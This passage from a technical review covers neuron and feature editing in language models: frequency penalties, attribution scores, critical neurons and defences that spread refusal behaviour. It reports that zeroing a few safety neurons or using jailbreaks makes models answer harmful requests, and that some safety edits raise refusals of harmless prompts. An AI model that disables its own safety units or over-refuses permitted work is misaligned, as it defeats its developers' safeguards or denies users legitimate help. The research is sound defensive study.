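- Some, mostly in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- Some in the last layers raise or lower the probability of all words that begin with a certain letter.
- Some hardly favour any particular word but control how confident the model is in its prediction. Removing one such pair made the model more certain.

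All of these matter whatever the text is about, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge of viruses has good reason to leave them alone. The word-class features are especially relevant to Farrell and colleagues' edit of Gemma-2-2B, which was in layer 3, because they cluster in layers 0 to 4. Many are active on just over 5% or 10% of tokens, so a 1% cut-off excludes them from editing.

Excluding another group of features, found in the middle layers, is harder to justify. These features seem to represent the current topic of the text, whatever it is. In one passage, a pair of them distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one of the two, the model's continuation often shifted toward the matching topic. A second model judging the continuations could usually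 identify the topic after seeing examples from the same passage, but with examples from other passages, it rated 53% to 80% of the continuations unclear. In a text about pathogens, such a feature might well represent the hazardous topic, but any frequency cut-off would exclude it. Clamping it would not solve the problem, because that would disturb the topic of every other text too.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a single line. Counting the features separately can understate how often the model uses that line. If each feature in a pair were active on 8% of tokens, both would pass a 10% cut-off, although the model uses the line on up to 16%. Clamping one to a negative value would also have almost the same effect as strongly activating the other. Such pairs are most common among very frequent features, so a 1% cut-off should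 avoid most of them.

The other weakness is that a rare feature can still support general abilities. Sun and colleagues list features that promote words beginning with "br", "sl" or "cu", each active on only 0.6% of tokens. A 1% cut-off would leave these features eligible for editing, although spelling matters in every subject. Whether a method then selects them depends on the target text. Abstracts full of words like "culture" and "curative", for example, could move the "cu" feature up the ranking.

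The study can't show where a cut-off should lie. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features, which might include the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Their threshold is 10% of tokens, while Farrell and colleagues' cut-off is 1% and Khoriaty and colleagues' is 0.01%. Most of the features on which Farrell's and Khoriaty's rules disagree are active on between 0.01% and 1% of tokens, and in that range frequency alone is little help in telling whether a feature serves one subject or many.

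## How well does firing frequency predict the damage an edit does?

Every rule that penalises or excludes frequently active units assumes that editing them does more damage to the rest of the model. Few researchers have tested this directly. A good test would edit many units one at a time, give every edit the same effect on its target, and check whether editing the units that fire most often does the most damage elsewhere.

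### Editing 294 units to equal effect

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Oskin trained a 12-layer transformer with 125 million parameters whose feed-forward units are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Each unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and combines them as A × B ("both present") or A × (1 − B) ("A without B"). Extra training terms push A and B towards 0 or 1, so a unit tends to be clearly on or off.

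Oskin edited 294 of these units. Each edit added a multiple of one word's vector to the unit's output vector, which makes the model more likely to produce that word when the unit fires. Oskin chose the multiples so that every edit promoted its word equally strongly, then measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions at positions where the unit does not fire.

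The damage from editing a unit correlated at +0.43 with its firing density, the share of positions where it fires, and at −0.56 with its crispness, the share of positions where its value lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If both are rank correlations, density accounts for about 18% of the variation in damage ranks and crispness for about 31%. Units with a crispness of at least 0.9 had a median damage of 0.000045, compared with 0.017 for units below 0.5. Units whose output vectors were easier to read as words tended to do more damage, so readability did not help identify safer units to edit.

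These correlations partly reflect how Oskin defined damage. A unit that is fully off multiplies its new output vector by zero, so the edit has no immediate effect at that position. Damage there can come only from activations too weak to count as firing, or from attention heads that carry changes from earlier positions. Crisp units have few weak activations, so they should do well on this measure whatever their role in the model.

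The measure also leaves out the positions where the unit fires, which matter most for a frequency penalty. If a unit fires on 90% of ordinary tokens, editing it directly changes the model's predictions on those tokens, but the measure counts none of these changes as damage. The correlation of 0.43 may therefore understate how well frequency predicts total damage.

The correlations may also partly reflect differences between layers, because most of the units with low crispness and high damage are in the first layer. The results also come from one training run of a small model that Oskin trained to have crisp units. Firing counts are probably less informative for ordinary gated neurons, which are almost never silent.

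### Neurons that separately trained models share

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, offer a different kind of evidence. They compared five GPT-2 Small models that differed in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons in one model whose activations closely matched those of a neuron in another. They ran the models on 5 million tokens and calculated

excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron in the other model − best correlation after randomly rotating that model's layer

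The rotation mixes the other model's neurons, so the second term measures how good a match could arise without shared neurons. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and about 5% of neurons qualified. Zeroing universal neurons raised the loss and changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing non-universal ones, with the largest effect in the first layer.

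A neuron can be "universal" without being general-purpose, because correlation does not depend on how often a neuron fires. Two neurons that respond only to the word "Thursday" would correlate almost perfectly, even though both are inactive on nearly all text. Nandan and colleagues do not report firing frequencies, so their result shows that some neurons matter more than others, but not that the neurons that fire most often matter more.

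The size of the contrast is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the comparison as zeroing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the network, and reports minimal change. Zeroing that many neurons should ruin a model's performance, so the comparison group was presumably much smaller.

### Three neurons that disable a 72B model

Zeroing very small sets of neurons has caused the most extreme damage on record. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such sets in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then started at the top of the ranking and zeroed one more neuron at a time until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

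Editing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced its scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. Editing three neurons also disabled Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Disabling Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct took 45 neurons, and its perplexity rose only to about 100.

For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every possible subset of the four neurons they had found. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

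| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the four neurons separately raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by a total of 0.09, while zeroing them together raised it by 11.4. No score that rates neurons one at a time, including firing frequency, could have predicted this. A selection method that adds up the general use of its chosen units would be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

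A frequency cut-off might still protect these neurons. Qin and colleagues do not report how often they fire, but if they are active on every token, a cut-off would exclude them from the edit. Activation size, however, did not identify them. In three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing the 1,000 neurons with the highest activations raised perplexity only modestly, as did zeroing the 1,000 with the largest gradients, so each list presumably missed at least one critical neuron.

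It is also unclear what Qin and colleagues count as a neuron. They place most of the critical neurons in the matrix that produces a feed-forward block's output, and their percentages imply that Llama-3.2-1B has about 62 million neurons. The model has only 131,072 hidden-layer neurons, so they may count outputs as well, and may count both separately at each token position.

### Neurons that act through normalisation

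Some neurons affect every prediction without favouring any particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied *entropy neurons*, which are in the last layer and have unusually long output vectors. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors point almost entirely along about a dozen directions that the model's output matrix maps to nearly zero, so the neurons have almost no direct effect on word scores.

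Entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model scores each word. Suppose the stream has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 12.5, so normalisation shrinks everything else to 80% of its former size. If the best word led the next one by 4 points of raw score, it now leads by 3.2, which makes it 25 times as likely as the next word instead of 55 times. The ranking of words stays the same, but the model is less confident.

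Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, both with the normalisation scale free to change and with it held fixed. Fixing the scale barely changed the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but made it much smaller for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B.

A firing count can't identify neurons with such a role, because another neuron that fires equally often might write a short vector that affects nothing. But some of the dense features described earlier also control confidence, so a frequency cut-off would probably protect at least some units with this role. Benchmark accuracy can also miss the damage, because a model that becomes overconfident still picks the same answers. Its perplexity, however, rises whenever it is confidently wrong.

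### What a count leaves out

Splitting up the average squared activation that Muhamed and colleagues used shows where frequency fits among the other causes of damage. If deleting a unit changes the model only slightly, the KL divergence is approximately

damage ≈ f × a² × ‖v‖² × s

Here f is the unit's activation frequency, a² is its average squared activation when it is active, ‖v‖ is the length of its output vector, and s measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in that direction. A frequency penalty uses only f. For example, before multiplying by s, a unit that is active on half of all tokens with an activation of 0.2 and an output vector of length 1 scores 0.02, while a unit that is active on 1% of tokens with an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 2 scores 1.44. The second unit changes the stream 72 times as much even though it fires 50 times less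 often.

The factor s depends on what later layers do with the unit's output. In Oskin's main model, an average of 21 later units relied on a given concept, and some concepts had about 1,200. Oskin then trained another version with a penalty on units that fire together, which lowered the average to 1.4 with no loss of quality. Changing a concept in the main model required editing a median of 562 units, and the damage grew with the strength of the edit. In the new version, editing one unit was enough, and the damage stayed near 0.0001. The two edits also differ in size, so this is only suggestive evidence that the number of later units relying on a concept affects the damage.

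Even activation size can be a poor predictor of the damage an edit does. In each layer of Oskin's main model, a single pattern of activity accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance among the A × B units. But when Oskin deleted those units from the eleventh layer and restored only this pattern, the model recovered just 3.7% of what it had lost, so most of the useful computation was in weaker patterns.

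The formula also applies to only one unit at a time. Deleting any single A × B unit in that model had almost no effect on the loss, but deleting all of them raised it by 0.65. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are an extreme case of the same problem.

### Better measures and what they cost

If frequency is a weak guide, a researcher could measure general importance in another way. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven importance scores on five models in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They treated each row of a weight matrix as a neuron, ranked all the rows in a model by each score, and deleted the lowest-scoring rows. If a score is accurate, these deletions should do little harm.

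Two of the scores use *attribution*, which estimates how much each row contributes to the model's output without deleting the row. *Integrated gradients* multiplies a row's activation by the gradient of the output, averaged over 16 steps between zero and the actual value. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and divides the credit for it among the rows, one layer at a time. A third score averages the two rankings. Eswar and colleagues did not test firing frequency, so mean activation is the nearest substitute. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after the deletions.

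| Score | Llama-3.2-1B, 5% deleted | Llama-3.2-3B, 5% deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, 30% deleted | Qwen3-8B, 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 993 | 419 | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Weight size | 13,100 | 12,700 | 1,050,000 | 7,380,000 |
| Weight size × input size | 844 | 12,000 | 360,083 | 19,500,000 |
| Mean activation | 430 | 495 | 139,874 | 65,900 |
| LRP | 21.1 | 18.2 | 830 | 724 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 17.2 | 98 | 229 |
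| LRP and gradients combined | 22.3 | 16.0 | 66 | 187 |

Before editing, the 1B and 3B models had perplexities of 16.5 and 13.3. Deleting the least active 5% of rows was about as harmful as deleting a random 5%, while deleting the 5% chosen by attribution did little damage. Deleting 30% badly damaged the models under every method, but attribution still did far less damage than the others.

Mean activation also ranked units nearly the same way with 8 text samples as with 128 (correlation 0.994), while LRP's rankings were less stable (0.913). So a score can be highly reproducible and still identify the wrong units. The same could be true of firing frequency estimated from millions of tokens.

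However, the test favoured attribution in two ways. Eswar and colleagues computed attribution from the model's loss on Wikipedia text, which is nearly the same quantity they then measured. They also ranked the rows of all layers and matrices together, so ranking by mean activation could remove much of a layer just because its activations are small. When *RACE* ranked feed-forward neurons within each layer, mean activation worked almost as well as a more elaborate score.

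Direct ablation deletes a unit and measures the effect, so it needs no estimate. But it needs a separate run of the model for each unit, as Li and Subramani explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Qwen3-4B has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so testing them all on one small batch of text would take almost ten hours, assuming a tenth of a second per run. Attribution can score all the neurons at once, and took Eswar and colleagues less than 15 minutes of computing time per model.

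| Measure of general importance | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Running the model on reference text | Leaves out the size and effect of what a unit writes |
| Mean activation | The same | Depends on the scale of each layer |
| Activation × length of output vector | The same | Leaves out what later layers do with the result |
| Gradient attribution | One to 16 backward passes per batch | Estimates can be wrong, and methods disagree |
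| Direct ablation | One run per unit and batch | Misses units that matter only together |

Attribution methods disagree widely. Li and Subramani used two of them to find the neurons behind the same task, and the two lists had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. A practical compromise is to rank all the units with a score that takes little compute, ablate only a shortlist one by one, and then ablate the final selection as a group. Only the group ablation could catch a set like the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

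### Attribution as the penalty

The second half of the audit uses attribution in place of frequency in a subtractive score. Eswar and colleagues wanted to make four instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests by deleting rows that promote compliance. They worked with Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and scored each row by

score = contrast − λ × rank by importance on Wikipedia text

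The contrast measures how much more a row promotes compliance on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones. Eswar and colleagues report that the same edits would ruin the model's perplexity without the penalty, though they list λ settings only from 0.2 to 0.8.

In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting 1% to 2% of rows, selected by attribution, raised refusals of requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. Selecting rows by mean activation instead lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. Perplexity rose by only two to four points with attribution, and the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts.

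The damage was much greater on other tests. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 22 to 34 points, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the method had to delete up to 10% of rows, and the model lost its mathematical ability. Attribution on Wikipedia text evidently protected the model's ability to predict such text but not its mathematics. The WikiText-2 filter in *RACE* left the same gap.

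Edits based on LRP and on integrated gradients both produced refusals, although the two methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top 1% of rows. If many different sets of rows can change the target behaviour, a researcher has some freedom to choose the set that does the least damage.

### Measuring damage at equal effect

Researchers can compare two edits fairly by varying the strength of each and measuring the damage when both change the target by the same amount, as Oskin did. They also have to choose which text positions to count. At equal effect, edits to ordinary neurons did 184 times as much damage as edits to Oskin's units in layers 6 to 8, counting only positions where the edited unit was silent. When Oskin counted all positions, the two kinds of edit differed by a factor of only 1.4. For a deletion, it is sensible to count all positions in ordinary text, since a general-purpose unit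 contributes at the positions where it fires.

The kind of ablation also matters, since zeroing can push a neuron to a value it never takes in normal use. Qin and colleagues scaled the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which normally has a perplexity of 5.5. Perplexity rose to 6.1 when they halved the activations, to 26 when they reversed the sign, and to 3.9 million when they set the activations to zero. Zeroing was far more harmful than reversing the sign, even though reversal moves the activations further from normal, perhaps because later layers depend more on the size of these activations than on their sign.

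Zeroing and mean replacement give largely similar results for larger groups of units. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with both and found that the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. It is safest to measure damage with the edit the developer intends to make, because a zeroing test can give a badly wrong estimate of the damage from clamping or mildly weakening the same unit.

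### Controls that could prove the selection wrong

Deleting any units can lower a model's performance, so a selection should be compared with a random control of the same size. Li and Subramani used controls with the same number and types of units as their selections. Eswar and colleagues also matched the number of rows in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing their selected rows raised refusals of medical requests to 77%, compared with 0.3% for random rows from the same layers, so the choice of layers can't explain the result. But they tested the controls only on harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show that editing the selected rows reduces general ability less than editing random ones.

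A comparison with randomly chosen neurons needs more than one draw. When Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons in one part of the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191. A few draws must have included vital neurons. To test the effect of frequency, a researcher would also need two groups of units that match in layers, group size and target scores and differ only in how often they fire. A difference in group size alone can spoil the comparison, as when the probe clamped up to eleven times as many neurons as Tripwire.

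Even a good random control can make a selection look more specific than it is. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and in Qwen3-4B. For each task they found the units that mattered on at least half of its examples, known as the task's *circuit*. They then compared deleting a task's own circuit with deleting those of the other five:

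specificity gap = accuracy lost by deleting the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by deleting another task's circuit

The table gives the average gap in percentage points for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units and method | Zeroing | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
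| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, deleting the selected heads and blocks lowered accuracy far more than deleting matched random ones, by 56% of the original accuracy on average. But deleting another task's circuit did about as much harm, with a gap of only 0.7 points, so these circuits are almost entirely general-purpose, which the random comparison alone would not have shown. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but Gemma-2-2B still lost 26% to 31% of its accuracy on four of the tasks when another task's neurons were deleted.

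The same experiments show that counting how often a unit is important can be as misleading as counting how often it fires. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 sparse autoencoder features were important on at least half of these prompts, yet zeroing them all left accuracy at 100%. Li and Subramani conclude that these features encode the fixed wording of the prompts, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts.

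Damage should be measured on examples that were not used to select the units. Li and Subramani chose units on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others. This guards against choosing units that looked important by chance in one sample, but the new examples still share the format and subject of the old ones. Eswar and colleagues used separate Wikipedia passages for their penalty and their perplexity test, and the small rise in perplexity did not reveal the loss in mathematics. They also chose the strength of each edit from 36 settings using the same refusal rates they reported, which makes those rates somewhat optimistic. A fairer test of capability loss would fix the settings first and then use subjects and formats absent from the reference set.

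## What is lost when shared units are left alone?

Penalising units for general use protects a model, but it also excludes units that would have helped change the target behaviour. If that behaviour depends mainly on shared units, the edit may become too weak to be useful.

### When shared units carry the behaviour

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how much a behaviour depends on shared neurons. A reward model scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Tanwar and Atanasova built reward models from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, all with under 2 billion parameters, and trained some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both.

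For each aim, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. The two lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for random lists spread over the layers in the same way. They then zeroed each group of neurons in the models trained for both aims.

| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy on harmlessness tests | Accuracy on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% |
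| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

An edit that spared the shared neurons would have lost most of its effect on harmlessness. Group size explains part of the difference. Two equally long lists with a Jaccard index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their members, so the shared group was about twice as large as the harmlessness-only group, but zeroing it had more than eight times the effect. Ranking by average activation also favours neurons that are strongly active on any text, so some of the ten-point drop may reflect general damage.

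How much is lost by excluding shared units depends on the type of unit and how it is scored. *NeuronTune* (2025) found only 64 to 104 neurons on both its safety and utility lists for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the number rose as either list grew. In the attention layers that Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied, excluding shared units would remove more than 90% of the candidates. In *RACE*, the attention neurons that passed the filter had only weak effects on coding. Shi, Shen and colleagues accept that their set difference may exclude some polysemantic safety neurons, but argue that the remaining safety neurons were sufficient.

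### The effect-against-damage curve

The four invented units A to D, introduced with the selection scores, show how the penalty strength λ balances an edit's effect against the damage it does. Suppose there is no selection budget, so the researcher edits every unit whose score T − λf is positive. Lowering λ then adds units in order of their ratio T/f, highest first.

| λ | Units edited | Share of total target score | Share of total general use |
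|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 12 to 40 | C | 15% | 1% |
| 2.3 to 12 | C, B | 38% | 5% |
| 1.1 to 2.3 | C, B, D | 65% | 31% |
| Below 1.1 | C, B, D, A | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the third column against the fourth gives an *effect-against-damage curve*. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, because each added unit brings less effect for the same amount of general use. λ sets the ratio of added effect to general use at which the researcher stops adding units. Real curves are less regular, because frequency is a rough guide to damage and the combined effect of several edits may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

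Tripwire's small and large budgets provide real points on such a curve. The next table shows the reduction in attack success divided by the loss in MT-Bench score, calculated from the results Zhao, Li and colleagues report for the permanent clamp.

| Model | Points of attack success removed per MT-Bench point lost: small budget | The same, for the step from small to large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 153 | 14 |
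| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 12 |

Editing the extra neurons improved safety much less for the same loss of ability. It may still be worth doing, because small differences matter when attack success is already low. In Llama-2-7B, editing them as well lowered attack success from 6.3% to 0.8%, so an attacker would need about eight times as many attempts on average.

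Other settings are never worth choosing, because they reduce general ability without lowering attack success. When Zhao, Li and colleagues loosened the threshold of the rival probe method in Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 17,234 neurons instead of 10,811. Attack success stayed at 0.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.08 to 3.15.

The strength of the edit matters as well as the number of units. *SafeNexus* (2026) amplifies safety neurons in models that read text, images and audio. Selecting 1% of neurons did not make the models much safer, but general ability tended to fall as the share grew, so the researchers chose 3%. Raising the amplification setting from 0 to 2 steadily lowered the attack success rate with little loss of ability. Beyond 2, both safety and ability got worse.

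Repeating a narrow edit can have the same result as a broader one. *UnAct* (2026) weakens units in image classifiers to make them forget a class of images. With a very narrow selection, one round made them forget the class only partly. A weakened unit scores lower in the next round, so later rounds mostly select new units, which widens the edit.

A developer can choose a point on the curve by setting the largest acceptable loss on each test of general ability and taking the strongest edit within those limits. Muhamed and colleagues did this by requiring each method to keep 99% of MMLU accuracy. A developer who needs a certain level of safety can instead take the least damaging edit that achieves it.

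Sometimes no setting meets both requirements, and the developer needs a method with a better trade-off. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares two methods at a similar level of forgetting in Qwen3-8B. Its selective method lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general ability, while training the whole model to forget kept 87.4%. Tripwire's detector also improves the trade-off. With it, moving from the small to the large budget lowered MT-Bench scores by at most 0.08 points in each of the four models.

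### Do the directions behind safety also carry general ability?

Anyone looking for a better selection score assumes that the network contains something specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They studied directions in the weights, and each direction can involve many neurons.

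They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. A singular value decomposition then ranked the directions of this change by how much of it they accounted for. Next, the researchers trained the aligned model further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of the new update Δ that lay along the chosen directions:

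kept update = UUᵀΔ

The columns of U are the chosen directions, which are orthonormal. The top directions contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, and no more of either than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful update.

However, the top directions had a larger effect on behaviour. The table compares keeping the top half of the directions with keeping a random half. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

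| Model | GSM8K accuracy: before / random half / top half / whole update | Harm score: before / random half / top half / whole update |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 23% / 25% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.37 / 3.51 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 53% / 55% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.78 / 1.92 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 64% / 65% / 72% | 1.47 / 1.62 / 1.81 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 74% / 76% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.53 / 1.66 / 2.12 |
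| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 25% / 26% / 30% | 1.74 / 2.09 / 2.61 / 3.41 |

In every model, the top directions made mathematical training more useful and harmful training more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any training more effective instead of encoding safety. MMLU accuracy and refusals of harmless prompts stayed stable in the two models they checked, so the harm scores do not simply reflect a loss of ability.

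The effect on harm was larger than the effect on accuracy, though. In Llama-2-7B, choosing the top directions instead of random ones raised the harm score by 0.52, or 31% of the increase from the whole update. It raised accuracy by one point, or 10% of the gain from the whole update. Differences of a point or two are partly due to rounding, but the table is stronger evidence that the directions are not exclusive to safety than that they matter equally for safety and accuracy.

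The researchers also trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but lowered harmfulness at a similar rate, so the method could not filter out the harmful part.

The top alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates with one another:

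overlap = (sum of the squared entries of QᵀR) / min(k, m)

Q holds the k main directions of one update, and R holds the m main directions of the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles, and 1 if one contains the other. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.1. The safety and harmful updates never shared the most directions, though they might be expected to because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the aligned models, the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most.

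A similar test of activations used 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two collections. The activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems.

A linear classifier, such as Tripwire's detector, may still be able to recognise harmful prompts. Suppose each harmful prompt produces a point (x, 1) and each harmless one a point (x, −1), where x varies widely. Both sets span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

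### Specific neurons inside a shared system

Ponkshe and colleagues' results do not rule out neurons that are fairly specific to safety. The singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the weights changed, so a neuron that changed little could matter greatly to refusal yet contribute little to the top-ranked directions. Tripwire's small budget covers only 0.09% of the candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, yet clamping them stopped most of the attacks that had worked before. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that particular directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting usefulness.

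Tripwire's success also doesn't show that safety as a whole is separable, because the rest of the network still has to turn the clamp's signal into a refusal. A few neurons can trigger that process fairly specifically even if it relies mostly on shared units.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradients from safety examples lie in a small subspace, so training on a single refusal can restore much of the safety that a model lost in later training. This need not contradict the subspace results, because the same few directions that account for most of a safety update could also matter to mathematics. If they do, a strong penalty on general use would rule out some of the most effective edits first.

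### Safety that rests on a few units

Concentrating safety in a few units creates another problem, because anyone who has a model's weights can disable those units. Some models are less vulnerable than others. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), removing the 50 top-ranked safety neurons from Qwen3-4B changed the wording of its answers but did not produce harmful content. Still, several research groups have tried to spread safety over more units.

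*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) spreads safety across more neurons while a developer trains a model for some other task. A linear classifier in each layer identifies the 5% of neurons (coordinates of the layer's activation vector) that best signal a harmful request. The method then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and with those neurons set to zero, and penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs. The zeroed neurons can't contribute to the second refusal, so other neurons must learn to produce it. The list is updated every 200 steps because new neurons become important as safety spreads.

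Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Falcon3-7B-Instruct on a sentiment task. The models gave harmful answers to 81% to 89% of harmful requests when their safety neurons were disabled, compared with 2% to 4% with NeuronGuard. In Llama, using a fixed list of neurons raised the rate from 4% to 29%, which supports updating the list regularly.

NeuronGuard lowered accuracy by one to five points on three text-classification tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 65% to 62% in Llama, from 65% to 58% in Qwen and from 68% to 66% in Falcon. The models had trained on these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about other abilities. The two main measures, task accuracy and attack success, do not capture over-refusal.

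The paper's mathematical guarantee does not establish the value of redundancy. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α, and that exploiting any one of them is enough:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With α = 0.05, this is 99.4% for 100 exposed neurons and 40% for ten. The guarantee comes from assuming that the neurons zeroed in training are no longer exposed. Under this formula, adding more exposed safety neurons would make the model less secure. Support for spreading safety therefore comes from the experiments.

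Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, propose *distributed safety alignment*. They estimate how much harder a refusal would become if each feed-forward neuron were zero:

score = average of max(0, −activation × ∂L/∂activation)

L is the loss on a recorded refusal. The method switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training and randomly drops 15% of the others at each step, so the model must learn to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones without them. All neurons are switched back on after training. The next table shows the share of harmful requests answered in the most severe pruning test, and GSM8K accuracy without pruning.

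| Model | Harmful answers after pruning: original / distributed | GSM8K: original / distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% / 10% | 62.3% / 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% / 3% | 73.6% / 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% / 6% | 79.2% / 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56% / 2% | 71.3% / 73.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% / 4% | 36.1% / 36.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 87% / 1% | 93.0% / 93.0% |

The method did not lower measured scores on GSM8K, but the gains probably come from the ordinary training examples, not from spreading safety. Much of the protection may also come from the training itself. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave 279 harmful answers out of 313, and the full method reduced that to 9. Plain fine-tuning and versions with only one kind of disruption reduced it to between 21 and 38.

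Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions, because many neurons can write to the same direction. Xie and colleagues also ran a test that disrupts refusal along a direction in the model's activations. In this test, the modified Qwen2.5-7B gave 289 harmful answers out of 313, only slightly fewer than the original model's 299. The modified Llama-3.2-3B was much better protected, giving 17 harmful answers compared with the original's 133.

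Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, had earlier applied a similar idea to attention. When training on harmful requests, they turn off a random half of the heads in each layer and double the remaining heads' outputs to keep the average the same. They leave all heads on for ordinary instructions, which receive 80% of the weight in the loss.

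Before this training, four jailbreak methods got harmful answers to between 38% and 100% of requests. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models and between 1% and 21% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues compare these results with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads. The table shows the side effects, with over-refusal measured on OR-Bench-Hard.

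| Model | MMLU: before / after | GSM8K: before / after | Over-refusal: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
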